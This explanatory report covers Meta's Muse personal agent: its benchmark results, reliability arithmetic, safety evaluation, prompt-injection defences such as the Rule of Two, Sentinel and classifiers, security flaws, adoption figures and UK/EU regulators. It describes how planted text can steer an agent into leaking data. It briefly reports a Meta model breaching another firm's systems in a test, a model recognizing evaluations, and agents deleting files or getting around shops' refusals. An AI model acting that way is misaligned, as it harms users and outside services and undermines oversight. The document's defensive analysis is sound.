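The agent was due to run on Muse Wonder, which scored even lower. In November the model scored 44 at its highest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, but it came out four weeks after Muse Wonder, so the 21-point gap overstates how far behind Meta was at launch. The gap to the best score in late October is 14 points, which is still large. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 46.

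Nor was Muse Wonder cheap for its level. It cost $6.95 per task on the index, while GPT-6.1 Sol cost $1.27 and scored 55.

Meta's models look better on the parts of the index closest to a personal agent's work. Muse Wonder Full led all models on the long PDF documents, passing every check on 33% of the tasks. Muse Wonder scored about 68% on AutomationBench-AA, the test of automated work tasks, level with GPT-6 Astra and ten points below Gemini 4 Argon. The overall score also includes research-level physics, which an agent that orders groceries doesn't need, so it probably understates how well the model suits Meta's purpose.

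"Frontier" was a fair description of Muse Wonder Full on the index at launch, and of both models on a few kinds of office work, but it was too generous for Muse Wonder as a general model. Constantin counts the launch claim as Meta's third of this kind that year, after Muse Spark in April and Muse Spark 1.3 in September. When Zuckerberg called Muse Wonder "our first frontier model" on Meta's October earnings call, he implicitly conceded that the earlier models had fallen short.

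### What a better model changes for the agent

Small improvements in an agent's reliability at each step add up to large ones over a whole task. Suppose a user asks the Muse agent to return a pair of boots that are too small and order the next size. The agent has to find the order in the user's email, open the shop's returns page, give a reason, choose a drop-off point, save the label, find the larger size, check the price and the delivery date, and ask for approval. With the clicks in between, this might take 20 steps.

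If each step works 95% of the time and a single error ruins the errand, the chance of completing two steps is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. The chance of completing all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If each step works 99% of the time, it rises to about 82%.

| Steps in the errand | Success at 95% per step | Success at 99% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 40 | 13% | 67% |
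| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |

A user might barely notice the difference between the two models on a short errand, but on a 40-step errand the model with 95% accuracy per step succeeds about one time in eight, while the model with 99% accuracy succeeds about two times in three. Making a fifth as many errors lets a model handle errands about five times as long with the same chance of success, since 100 steps at 99% succeed about as often as 20 steps at 95%.

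These percentages are only an illustration, since real agents can repair some of their mistakes. If the weaker model repaired four out of five of its errors, only 1% of its steps would do lasting damage, and it would do as well as the model that works 99% of the time. Persistence and recovery, which Meta stresses in its description of Muse Wonder, may therefore matter as much as avoiding errors.

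Other mistakes are harder to recover from. If the agent misreads the request and looks for size 8 when the user needs size 9, the errand will fail even if every later step goes perfectly. The agent also can't take back an email it has sent.

Persistence also has a drawback, because an agent that keeps trying other approaches may treat a shop's refusal to admit agents as an obstacle to get around. Meta says it designed Muse Wonder to check with users before important actions, but a user who wants the boots may not be the best judge of whether the shop's rules allow the action.

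Wang has described reliability as the main difficulty in building the agent. In an interview with the podcast host David Senra, which Huxiu published in Chinese translation as *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026), he said Meta's team had a prototype within a week or two in February, then spent the next seven months dealing with unstable models and a poor user experience. The team listed more than 100 capabilities, then tested and trained them one by one. The longer second phase is unsurprising, because a prototype can impress people by completing an errand once, but customers expect it to work every time.

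Fewer failures also save money, though perhaps not enough to pay for a larger model. At a 36% success rate, an agent needs an average of 2.8 attempts per completed errand, compared with 1.2 at 82%. The more reliable model could therefore cost up to 2.3 times as much per attempt without raising the cost of a completed errand. Muse Wonder's input price is 3.2 times that of Muse Spark 1.3. But a failure can also cost the user far more than the tokens, for example if the agent buys two pairs of the wrong boots. Whether Muse Wonder is worth the higher price for an agent depends on that cost and on how often each model fails at real errands, which Meta has not published.

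Meta is training smaller models to reduce the cost. In October Zuckerberg promised that they would have "Muse Wonder-level intelligence", and by November 9 Meta had released Muse Ember, which cost only $0.14 per task, about a fiftieth as much as Muse Wonder. Muse Ember fell short of that promise overall, scoring eight points less than Muse Wonder on the Intelligence Index, but it matched Muse Wonder on AutomationBench-AA, a test of agent work. Its main weakness was factual knowledge. On one test it answered only 21.1% of the questions correctly and declined to answer 64%, which is useful behavior in an agent that can look things up.

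### Meta's evidence from users

On the October 21 call, Zuckerberg said that Muse Wonder "improves quality, engagement, and retention further" in the agent. Retention is the share of people who keep using a product after they start. He concluded that the agent would keep improving as Meta's models became more intelligent.

Zuckerberg gave no figures, so the claim is hard to assess. Meta had released Muse Wonder only nine days earlier, too recently to learn much about whether people keep using the agent, unless it had tested the model there before the release. Subscribers were also to get Muse Wonder first, and people who pay for an agent probably use it more than others do, whichever model it runs on. A fair test would give Muse Wonder to a random half of the subscribers and compare the two halves. Meta routinely runs such experiments on its other products and may have done so here, but Zuckerberg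 didn't say.

More engagement is also an ambiguous sign for an agent, because people may write to it more often when it handles more of their errands or when they have to correct it. A better measure would combine completed errands per user with how often users had to step in.

### The safety evaluation

Meta evaluates its strongest models under its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI. For each area, Meta describes catastrophic outcomes and how a model might help cause them. If tests indicate that a model would contribute substantially to such an outcome, its release depends on safeguards. Meta assessed an earlier model in the same three areas in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*.

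Meta could not rule out that Muse Wonder, without safeguards, would reach the high-risk threshold for chemical and biological misuse. With safeguards, Meta rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower in all three areas, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*. The model's safety in this area therefore depends on how well the safeguards work, including when people try to get around them. Meta trained the models to refuse requests that would help someone cause harm, while still helping with defensive work such as finding flaws in code.

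Meta called Muse Wonder its "most aligned model to date" and promised a fuller report with more safety tests. That claim sets a low bar, because it only compares the model with Meta's earlier ones. Outside testing would be more convincing. It would be especially useful for this family of models, because Apollo Research had found that the first Muse Spark often recognized when it was being tested.

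Axios reported in September that one of Meta's models had breached another company's systems during a test, after a contractor gave the model internet access. Wang said at the time that Meta had increased its spending on safety and had not needed to pause any work.

The three catastrophic risks are very different from the mistakes an agent might make on ordinary errands, such as emailing the wrong person or buying the wrong boots. For those, the most useful part of the evaluation is Meta's list of known weaknesses. It includes inaccurate or biased answers, poor spatial understanding and errors in reasoning over several steps, which accumulate on a long errand. Meta also trained the models not to share private information without permission, and it recommends that a person confirm any action that cannot be undone.

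## Permission, privacy and security

An agent can email the wrong person because its model made a mistake or because an outsider tricked it. The best-known trick is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in an email or on a web page and the model treats it as the user's instructions. This can happen because the model receives the user's request, the developer's rules and the email all as text, and cannot reliably tell which parts to obey.

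In October 2025, before it launched the agent, Meta published *Agents Rule of Two*, a guide for developers that describes prompt injection as a "fundamental, unsolved weakness" of all language models.

### The Rule of Two

The rule assumes that some attacks will get through and tries to limit the damage. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises, an unsupervised agent should have no more than two of these properties in any one session:

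- It processes content that outsiders may have written, such as incoming email or web pages.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or send information to others.

If an agent has all three, it can read text planted by an attacker, access sensitive data and send that data to the attacker. Removing any one of the three blocks this attack. Meta took the idea partly from a similar rule for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, and partly from what the software developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta".

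Suppose a user asks Hatch to answer the replies to a child's birthday invitation. Some come from parents the user has never written to, and a new caterer wants to know where to deliver the food. The agent needs the user's address, the calendar and an old email about a guest's nut allergy, and then it has to send the responses. This errand requires all three properties, as do many of the tasks that make an agent more useful than a chatbot.

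Meta's guide goes through the possible restrictions for an imaginary assistant named Email-Bot. Each restriction would also make Hatch safer when handling the party, but would have some drawback for the user.

| Restriction | How it protects the user | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads mail only from trusted senders | A stranger's planted text never reaches the model | Replies to the caterer and to unfamiliar parents |
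| The agent has no private data | An attacker finds nothing worth stealing | Any answer that depends on the address, the calendar or the allergy |
| The agent sends nothing to new recipients without approval | The user can stop a bad message | The time it takes to check the replies |

Only approval, among these restrictions, still lets the agent finish the errand. So when an agent needs all three properties, Meta's rule calls for supervision, either by a person who approves its actions or by "another reliable means of validation".

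The guide also allows an agent to start a new session with an empty memory, or to disconnect from the outside before it opens private data. Neither option suits the Muse agent very well, because it keeps one long-running conversation with each user and often needs both the web and the inbox for the same task.

Meta acknowledged that the rule does not protect against an agent's own errors, such as ordering the wrong boots, and that it can fail if users confirm requests without reading them. Meta also expected that stopping to ask a person might be "disruptive or ineffective" during background tasks. The Muse agent does much of its work in the background. In 2025 Meta said it would research whether oversight agents could approve some requests, and the released product has a separate supervisor, Sentinel.

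### Safety work before the launch

In the post *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Sheasha (2026), a vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, writes that Meta employees had been using the agent since early 2026. They gave it access to their inboxes and calendars and let it run unattended, which "didn't always work out as planned". Sheasha writes that making the agent safer took most of the effort on the project, which is consistent with The Information's September 3 report.

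Meta employee Summer Yue had already had an accident with another agent. She gave an OpenClaw agent access to her email, and it deleted files from her Mac, according to Axios. Her post about it went viral. Nobody had attacked the agent, so a defense against prompt injection would not have helped.

Meta trained its model to be aware of prompt injection, then designed the rest of the system on the assumption that the training would sometimes fail. The agent works in a closed-off compartment of the user's virtual machine. Several protections run on the same machine but outside that compartment, where the agent can't change them:

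- **Classifiers**, which are models trained to sort text into categories, inspect what goes into and comes out of the main model. They look for signs of prompt injection, among other threats.
- **The credential store** holds the passwords and digital keys for the services a user has connected.
- **Sentinel**, besides approving what leaves the virtual machine, adds the real key at the last moment when the agent uses a connected service, so the agent never has it.

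Because the agent never sees the user's passwords, planted text can't trick it into revealing one. It could still misuse an account that a password opens, so the user's permissions also matter.

Meta tested these defenses with staged attacks and a private bug bounty, a program that pays outside researchers for reporting flaws. On launch day it opened the bounty to everyone. It pays up to $300,000 for a valid report, and up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection against a single user. Payments this large give skilled people a reason to report a flaw to Meta instead of selling it. Sheasha admitted that the agent "can and will still make mistakes".

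### What Meta promised users

Meta restricted the agent to people aged 18 and over, as Ortutay reported. In its launch announcement, the company made six main promises about control and data.

| Promise | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The agent checks with the user before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase | Users may approve without reading, or give permission in advance |
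| Users choose which apps to connect and how much access to give, and can change this at any time | Broad access is convenient, so people may grant more than an errand needs |
| Users can see a complete record of what the agent has done and plans to do | The record may reveal a mistake only after it has happened |
| The agent can't see passwords or payment details | It can still act in the accounts |
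| Meta's ad systems don't receive conversations or data from the virtual machine | Users have to trust Meta to keep to this |
| Users can opt out of having their interactions train Meta's models | Meta may use them unless the user opts out |

The approval system depends on Sentinel, which can allow an action, block it or ask the user. A permission can cover a single task, service or purchase, or a limited period. For the birthday party, the user might let the agent email the caterer until Saturday without asking each time. If planted text misled the agent, it could send the caterer a foolish email, but it would still need approval to email anyone else. A standing permission to email anybody would remove most of that protection.

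Meta's executives told Axios they knew that people who have to approve every small action may start to approve by reflex. An agent that asked 15 times a day would show its user more than 5,000 requests a year, nearly all of them harmless, and few people would still be reading carefully by the end. Meta's answer is to require approval for sensitive actions and let lower-risk tasks go ahead once the user has authorized them. That is sensible, but someone has to decide in advance what counts as low risk, and even a routine task like emailing a colleague can become risky if the agent attaches the wrong file.

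A user's approval also doesn't guarantee that an outside service will accept the agent. The restaurant booking service Resy has made clear that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios. A user could therefore lose their Resy account by approving a dinner reservation.

The two promises about data are narrower than they may sound. Meta can use people's queries to its models by default, and many users will never find the setting that stops this. Meta did not specify in the launch announcement whether the "interactions" it may train on include the emails and documents that the agent reads during an errand. The advertising promise covers conversations and the contents of the virtual machine, but many online shops already send Meta records of their sales to measure how well their ads work. Records of the agent's purchases could reach Meta that way, like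 those of any other purchase. The link to ads that Zuckerberg described in October would be another exception for users who choose it.

An employee can connect a work account to the agent, but the record of its actions goes to the employee, not to the company's security staff. Columbus (2026), in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*, found no administrator's console or way to export the record to a company's monitoring software. In a test by VentureBeat, the technology site that published the article, the agent added a row to a connected Google spreadsheet in nine seconds. The account was personal, so the test does not show whether a company's own controls would have stopped the agent. Meta did not respond to VentureBeat before publication.

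### The present virtual machine and the Confidential VM

Each user's virtual machine keeps other users' agents out, but Meta owns the computers it runs on. SiliconANGLE describes the company as trying to convince people that it "won't go snooping" in their data. Meta's policy forbids its staff to look at that data, but David Singleton, who leads engineering for consumer products at Meta Superintelligence Labs, has acknowledged that they technically could. Sheasha writes that the agent also sends limited data out of the virtual machine for inference and for telemetry, which is technical measurements of how a product is running.

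Meta has announced a stricter version, Muse Confidential VM, which would encrypt the whole virtual machine, including the user's data and conversations with the agent, with a key that only the user holds. Meta would then be technically unable to read any of it, instead of only promising not to. This would matter if a dishonest employee tried to read someone's emails, a court ordered Meta to hand them over, or future management changed the policy.

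Encryption normally protects data while it is being stored or sent. A computer has to decrypt the data to work on it, and whoever controls the computer can usually read it then. Meta has faced this problem before in WhatsApp, where it wanted to summarize people's messages with AI without being able to read them. Its solution, Private Processing, uses special hardware from AMD and Nvidia to process the messages in a sealed-off part of the computer. The security company Trail of Bits audited the system. One lesson it reported in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) was that developers must verify all the critical data such a system relies on before trusting it.

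Similar hardware would be an obvious choice for the Confidential VM, though an agent is a harder case than summarizing a group chat, which takes a few seconds. An agent stores years of email, runs a browser and may wait overnight for an airline to reply while its user's phone is off. Meta did not explain in the launch announcement how the agent would use the key during those hours, or what would happen to the data if the user lost the key.

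The Confidential VM would not prevent prompt injection either. An agent has to read email to answer it, so text planted in a message would still reach the model. Shops and email providers would continue to see what the agent does in their services.

Meta does not appear to have released the Confidential VM, the fully private mode in Zuckerberg's August essay. The essay gave no date, but at the launch Meta promised the feature for "later this year", and Axios reported that the company was aiming for a release before the end of 2026. On September 22, Columbus described it as still planned, and there had been no report of a release by December 5.

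### Problems reported in September

**Employees' concerns.** Paul (2026), in *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails*, reported for Reuters on launch day that Meta had released the agent despite internal concerns that it mismanaged its access. The concerns predated public access, so any harm up to then would have fallen on Meta's staff and the people they dealt with. In a post the same day, the closest thing to a public reply, Sheasha conceded that early use had sometimes gone wrong and argued that the safeguards would make mistakes rarer and less damaging.

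On September 17, Meta released a Mac version of the app that can, with the user's permission, read local files, messages, notes and calendars. Four days later, security researcher Patrick Wardle publicly disclosed a flaw in it. According to Columbus, malicious software already on a user's Mac could take control of the user's agent. In Wardle's demonstration, this revealed the location of a linked iPhone. No attack on a real user is known.

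Meta fixed the app within a day, and Wardle confirmed that the fix worked. Singleton replied that an attacker could not exploit the flaw remotely. That is true, but Wardle pointed out that attackers can trick people into running malicious software on their own computers. The flaw showed that the protections in Meta's data centers, which it did not defeat, are not enough once people install an app with access to so much of what is on their computer.

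**The virtual machine.** An outside researcher reported a more worrying flaw through the bug bounty. It could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine, where the agent keeps emails and files. Reuters' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* (2026) summarizes The Information's September 25 story, which drew on an internal incident report. Meta at first rated the flaw SEV-2, the third-highest of five levels, which it typically uses for incidents with significant impact. There is no report of anyone using the flaw against a customer.

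Meta responded by adding a clearer safety warning to the agent. On its own, this would be a weak remedy for such a flaw, because a warning helps only users who read it and act on it. Meta did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

Outside researchers found both problems. Wardle published his findings, so users of the Mac app knew about the flaw almost at once. The other researcher told Meta privately, as bug bounties require, and the public found out only because someone showed The Information the incident report. Private reporting is normal and gives a company time to fix a flaw before criminals hear of it, but it also means that outsiders can't judge the agent's security by the number of publicly known flaws.

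In *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, Koebler (2026) reported on October 5 that Meta's own engineers had also found flaws in the isolation of the virtual machines shortly before the launch and hurried to fix them.

### Whether people should trust it

Many critics have more doubts about Meta than about the agent's design. Gear Live (2026) thought the agent could be worth the money for people who already use Meta's apps for much of their daily lives. But it told readers who had deliberately kept their calendar and inbox away from Meta that nothing in the launch was "a reason to stop" doing so.

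Meta's recent record with AI products gives some grounds for concern. In 2025 the company fixed a flaw in its Meta AI chatbot that could have exposed other people's conversations. It found no evidence of abuse and paid the researcher who reported the flaw, according to Dataconomy (2025). Some users of the chatbot's app had also made private conversations public by mistake because they misunderstood what a control in the app did. Users could make the same kind of mistake with an agent, whose permissions are far more complicated than a button for sharing a chat.

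The main argument for the design is that it improves on earlier agents. People who run OpenClaw have to secure it themselves, and Yue's accident suggests that even people in the industry can get this wrong. Meta has made cautious security decisions for its users. Separating the agent from its credentials and from the program that approves its actions is sound engineering, though Meta's claim that "no other agent provides" such protections is marketing.

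Having one company run everyone's agents makes a security failure more serious. An attacker who breaks into one person's OpenClaw server gets one person's email. Meta keeps all its users' data in its own data centers, so a serious failure there could affect a very large number of people, and attackers have more to gain by looking for one. But Meta can afford a large security team and can patch every virtual machine at once, while people who run their own agents may not install updates for months.

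Someone who would otherwise give OpenClaw free access to an email account is therefore probably safer with the Muse agent. The design protects users much less from Meta itself, because until the Confidential VM arrives they can rely only on the company's policy. Even after it arrives, most users could not check the encryption themselves. They would need an outside firm to audit it and publish the results, as Trail of Bits did for WhatsApp.

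## The launch as Muse and its first months

Meta opened the Muse agent to adults in the United States on September 8, 2026. They could use it on iPhones, Android phones and the web, or message it through WhatsApp. Some later coverage dates the launch to August, perhaps because Zuckerberg's essay on personal superintelligence and the last big report on Hatch appeared that month.

Muse next became available in Canada, on Friday, September 18 (Blake, 2026, *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Now Available in Canada*). Meta announced the launch in a post on X that ended "Where to next?" The United Kingdom followed more than two months later, and then the European Union.

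| Date (2026) | What Meta released |
|---|---|
| September 8 | The agent in the United States, on iOS, Android and the web |
| September 17 | A Mac app |
| September 18 | The agent in Canada |
| September 29 | A version for small businesses |
| November 24 | The agent in the United Kingdom |
| December 3 | Muse Charm, a pocket device for talking to the agent |
| December 7 | The agent in the European Union |

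The small-business version launched in Canada and the United States on the same day, according to *Meta Launches Muse for Small Business in Canada* (Quintet, 2026). This version connects the agent to a company's Instagram and Facebook accounts and to business software.

*Meta's Muse AI Agent Expands to the European Union* (Vegvari, 2026) reports that users can connect the agent to Gmail, Google Calendar, Outlook and Spotify. Outlook was also one of the five services that Meta reportedly imitated to train Hatch.

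### Downloads, accounts and users

Reports on the agent's popularity use several measures that are easy to mix up. Downloads include people who installed the app and soon deleted it, but leave out people who use the agent only on the web or in WhatsApp. Setting up an agent takes more effort, but the number of people who have ever done so includes those who have since lost interest. Weekly and daily users are people who used the agent at least once in a given week or day. Those numbers fall when people leave, so they are better evidence of how useful the product is.

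| Date (2026) | Figure | What it counts | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| By October 1 | 5 million | Downloads in the first 22 days | Sensor Tower |
| By October 1 | More than 3 million | Weekly users | The Information |
| October 21 | More than 10 million | People who had set up an agent | Zuckerberg |
| October 21 | About 25% of those people | Daily users | Zuckerberg |
| November 9 | More than 11 million | "Users" in the US and Canada | Business Matters |

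The first of these figures came from Sensor Tower, which estimates app downloads. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta’s Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users* that only 23 apps had ever passed 5 million downloads in their first 22 days. Muse was also ahead of ChatGPT and Grok at the same stage. The comparison with ChatGPT is a little unfair, because ChatGPT had been a popular website for about six months before OpenAI released an app, and its website users in that time weren't counted as downloads.

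Hutchinson takes the 3 million weekly users as a sign that the app was keeping people's interest, but three weeks after launch is too early to tell. At that point, many of a week's users are trying the product for the first time and may not come back.

On October 21, Zuckerberg told investors that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up an agent. The Associated Press story *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) called them accounts in its headline, while Osmonbekov's headline said 10 million people had "used" the agent. "Accounts" is closer to what Zuckerberg said, since a person can choose a name and an avatar for an agent and never give it a task.

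Growth seems to have slowed after that. Ingham (2026), in *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks*, put the number at more than 11 million on November 9. The agent had gained an average of over 230,000 people a day in its first 43 days. Over the next 19 days it gained at most about 105,000 a day, since the largest increase these rounded figures allow is from just over 10 million to just under 12 million. The 11 million figure may already have been some days old when Ingham's article appeared, in which case the slowdown was milder. Some slowing was likely anyway, because a new app usually attracts its most eager users first.

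### What a quarter of users a day means

A quarter of 10 million is about 2.5 million daily users. They could be the same people every day, with the other 7.5 million having given up on the agent, or all 10 million could be using it every fourth day. Meta would have a smaller but very loyal group of customers in the first case and a large group with an occasional need in the second. The number of weekly users would show which case is closer to the truth, since it would be 2.5 million in the first and 10 million in the second. The 3 million weekly users reported around October 1 don't settle the question, because far fewer people had set up an agent by then.

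It is also unclear what counts as using an agent. Someone who opens the app to plan a holiday has used it, but someone who only taps a button to approve an email, or tells the agent to stop suggesting Halloween costumes, may count too. An agent can also track flight prices all week for someone who never opens the app. Daily use was designed as a measure for social networks, where a visit is the product, and it fits an agent less well because a good agent should save its user some visits.

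Zuckerberg said the daily share was more than twice what Threads, Meta's rival to X, had when it started, and more than twice what Meta believed other AI apps had when they started. The Threads figure was easy to beat because anyone with an Instagram account could join in a few taps, and many people did so out of curiosity. The comparison with other AI apps would be more impressive, but it relies on Meta's estimates of its competitors' numbers.

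He also said that for the earliest adopters, retention seemed to improve the longer they used the agent. This may be partly because people with no real use for an agent quit early, and those who remained were less likely to quit even if the agent had not become any better for them.

Zuckerberg concluded from these figures that the agent had "clear product-market fit", meaning that enough people wanted it to justify expanding it. Six weeks is a short time for such a conclusion, but the figures do show unusual early interest, and the agent had been first in Apple's App Store almost every day. It was still tiny compared with Meta's other apps, which had 3.64 billion daily users, about 1,500 times as many. Zuckerberg said Meta was building the capacity to serve more than a billion people over the next few years.

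### How much people buy

Shopping is the most common use of the agent. Zuckerberg said that more than a quarter of users shop with it and that their average purchase is over $200. The next most common use is connecting it to email, calendars and other tools for organizing their lives.

These two numbers aren't enough to work out total spending. If a quarter of everyone who had set up an agent made one $200 purchase, they would have spent $500 million. If Zuckerberg meant a quarter of the people who use the agent on a given day, the same calculation gives $125 million. Repeat purchases would raise either total, and both would be lower if "engaging" in shopping includes people who asked the agent to compare prices but bought nothing.

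An average can also be much higher than the typical purchase. Nine $60 orders and one $1,500 flight, for example, average $204. People may well be using the agent mostly for groceries and gifts, with a few expensive trips raising the average.

Two remarks about Meta's partners still suggest that the amounts are substantial. Zuckerberg said that in the first week Meta had to work with Stripe to raise credit limits because people were spending more than expected. Plaid, which links people's bank accounts to other software, told Meta it had never seen such activity on any other service. Both remarks come from Meta, and neither includes a number. The first is better evidence, because a company has little reason to raise a payment limit unless customers are reaching it. People also made many of these purchases without Amazon, the largest American online store, which had been blocking the agent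 since September 20.

Plaid's remark also partly answers a question Axios raised at the launch about whether mainstream consumers would give an agent more and more access to their personal data. Evidently many early users were willing to connect their bank accounts within six weeks, but people who try a new agent in its first month are probably more trusting of technology than most.

Zuckerberg's shopping figures leave out three things that would show whether the agent is a good product as well as a popular one:

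- **Failed errands.** Someone who asks for running shoes, waits while the agent gets stuck at the checkout and then buys the shoes on their own phone may still count as having shopped with it.
- **Returns.** A high rate would suggest that the agent often picks the wrong thing. Stripe must know part of this, because its Link wallet covers returns on eligible purchases.
- **Paying subscribers.** The number of people who set up a free agent doesn't show how many think it is worth $20 a month.

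### What reviewers found

Reviewers report what they asked the agent for and what they got, which usage figures don't show. In tests by Gizmodo, VentureBeat and Radochia, the agent managed small creative projects, a spreadsheet entry and a roundup of articles. Its clearest failure was three bad video games.

A mistake in any of these tasks would have done the reviewer little harm and been easy to see, so the tasks are weak evidence about the agent's most common use. A proper test of shopping would mean placing perhaps 30 orders with real money and counting the wrong sizes, late deliveries and shops that refused the agent.

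The reviewers' verdicts differ more than their results. Radochia recommended the agent to people new to AI, mainly because it is so easy to start using, but that is little evidence of how well it handles a difficult errand.

The harshest verdict came four days after the launch, in the TechRadar opinion piece *Mark Zuckerberg's Muse personal AI agent is a work accessory* (Moore, 2026). The rest of the headline describes its designers as "people who don't do real work", and the line below it accuses the agent of wanting "to take the life out of your life". The objection is to the product's purpose, so making the agent more reliable would not address it.

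The objection is somewhat persuasive for some of Meta's own examples, such as the dinner party invitations and the Father's Day present. Part of the point of a present is that someone took the trouble to choose it. But Meta also promotes the agent for lowering bills, and hardly anyone would miss an hour on the phone with a cable company. People can decide for themselves which errands to hand over. The objection is stronger against an agent that suggests errands unprompted, because its suggestions encourage people to hand over more.

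### Glasses and the Muse Charm

At the launch, Meta said the agent was "coming soon" to its AI glasses. The company has sold millions of pairs, according to Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel*, so the agent could reach many people who already own one. On October 21, Zuckerberg said the rollout to the glasses would begin in November, but it is unclear whether it did.

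Meta has also released the Muse Charm, a wearable made for the agent, with a small touchscreen that shows the user's Muse mascot. Meta began taking orders on December 1 at $299, with a launch date of December 3, according to a MacRumors report quoted in *Muse Charm* (Tsai, 2026). People mostly control the device by voice, pressing a side button before asking a question or giving the agent a task. Meta also promotes it for taking notes and setting reminders.

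*Meta's Muse Charm is on sale now for $299* (Bell, 2026) reports that customers can buy a Charm only by asking their agent to order it. The sale therefore demonstrates the agent's ability to shop and limits the first buyers to people who already use it. *Meta's $299 Muse Charm AI Device Goes on Sale in the U.S* (Levytam, 2026) says the price includes a year of Verizon 5G service, which should let the Charm reach the agent in Meta's data center without a phone nearby.

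The Charm is either the AI pendant that Meta had planned to test in spring 2027, several months early, or a separate, simpler product that Meta finished first.

The startup Humane failed with a similar device, the Ai Pin, a small voice-controlled computer worn on clothing. Humane began selling it in 2024 for $699 plus a monthly fee and discontinued it in February 2025. The Charm is much cheaper, and its agent can do more than the Ai Pin could. But most people who might want a Charm already carry a phone that runs the same agent on a larger screen. The Charm will probably appeal most to people who want to dictate a note or a request without being distracted by their phone.

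### Regulators in the United Kingdom and the European Union

*Meta Brings Its Muse AI Agent to the UK* (Levytam, 2026) reports that the British version launched on November 24 with support for local retailers and travel services. Two regulators had been talking with Meta before the launch, and both issued statements that day.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer protection law, reported that after several weeks of discussions, Meta had changed its terms and conditions to make them fairer to consumers (CMA, 2026). The CMA did not specify which terms, but its general advice to companies gives an idea of what concerned it. It advises that terms should not surprise customers about who is responsible when something goes wrong, and that an agent should work as advertised. For instance, if the agent orders the wrong boots, the customer should not discover only then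 that the terms leave them to pay.

The CMA said it would keep reviewing how the agent behaves and would "not hesitate to act" if it had concerns. It advised people to check their settings regularly and suggested that some might want to give the agent more freedom gradually as they got used to it. It also published a form where people can report problems with Muse or any other agent. If enough people fill it in, regulators could learn about failed errands that Meta's own figures leave out.

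The second regulator, the ICO, oversees data protection. Its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) announced that Meta had agreed to a voluntary scheme under which the ICO will monitor the technology, users' experiences and their feedback. The ICO had also told Meta before the launch that both users and "the wider public" must be able to understand and control how the product uses their data. This is harder to achieve for the wider public, because when someone connects an inbox, the agent can read messages from friends, doctors and colleagues who never agreed to this and may not know that the agent exists.

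Neither the CMA nor the ICO has announced a penalty. The monitoring scheme depends on Meta's cooperation, but the ICO can still use its ordinary legal powers if the company breaks data protection law. Both regulators also belong to a group with the financial and communications regulators, and that group wrote to government ministers about personal agents on November 16. The CMA expects other companies to bring similar products to the UK in the coming months, and it may treat them the way it has treated Meta.

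The app appeared in online stores in the EU on December 7, and users in Germany and Romania noticed it before Meta announced it. Meta confirmed the launch later that day in *Meet Muse* (2026), which gives examples such as booking a ski weekend in the French Alps. As in the US, the agent is for adults.

European users decide separately what the agent may read, whether Meta may use their conversations to improve its models, and whether to approve a particular email or purchase, according to GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls for access* (2026). Turning off training therefore doesn't stop the agent from reading their email.

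According to Vegvari, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed on November 30 that Meta had informed the European Commission of the launch in advance. The agent does not currently fall under the Digital Markets Act, the EU law that places extra duties on the largest online platforms. Regulators designate services under that law one at a time, and a usual threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, about four times the number of people who had set up the agent in the US and Canada by November. The extra duties therefore probably won't apply for some time unless the Commission acts sooner. General European privacy and consumer protection law applies from the first day.
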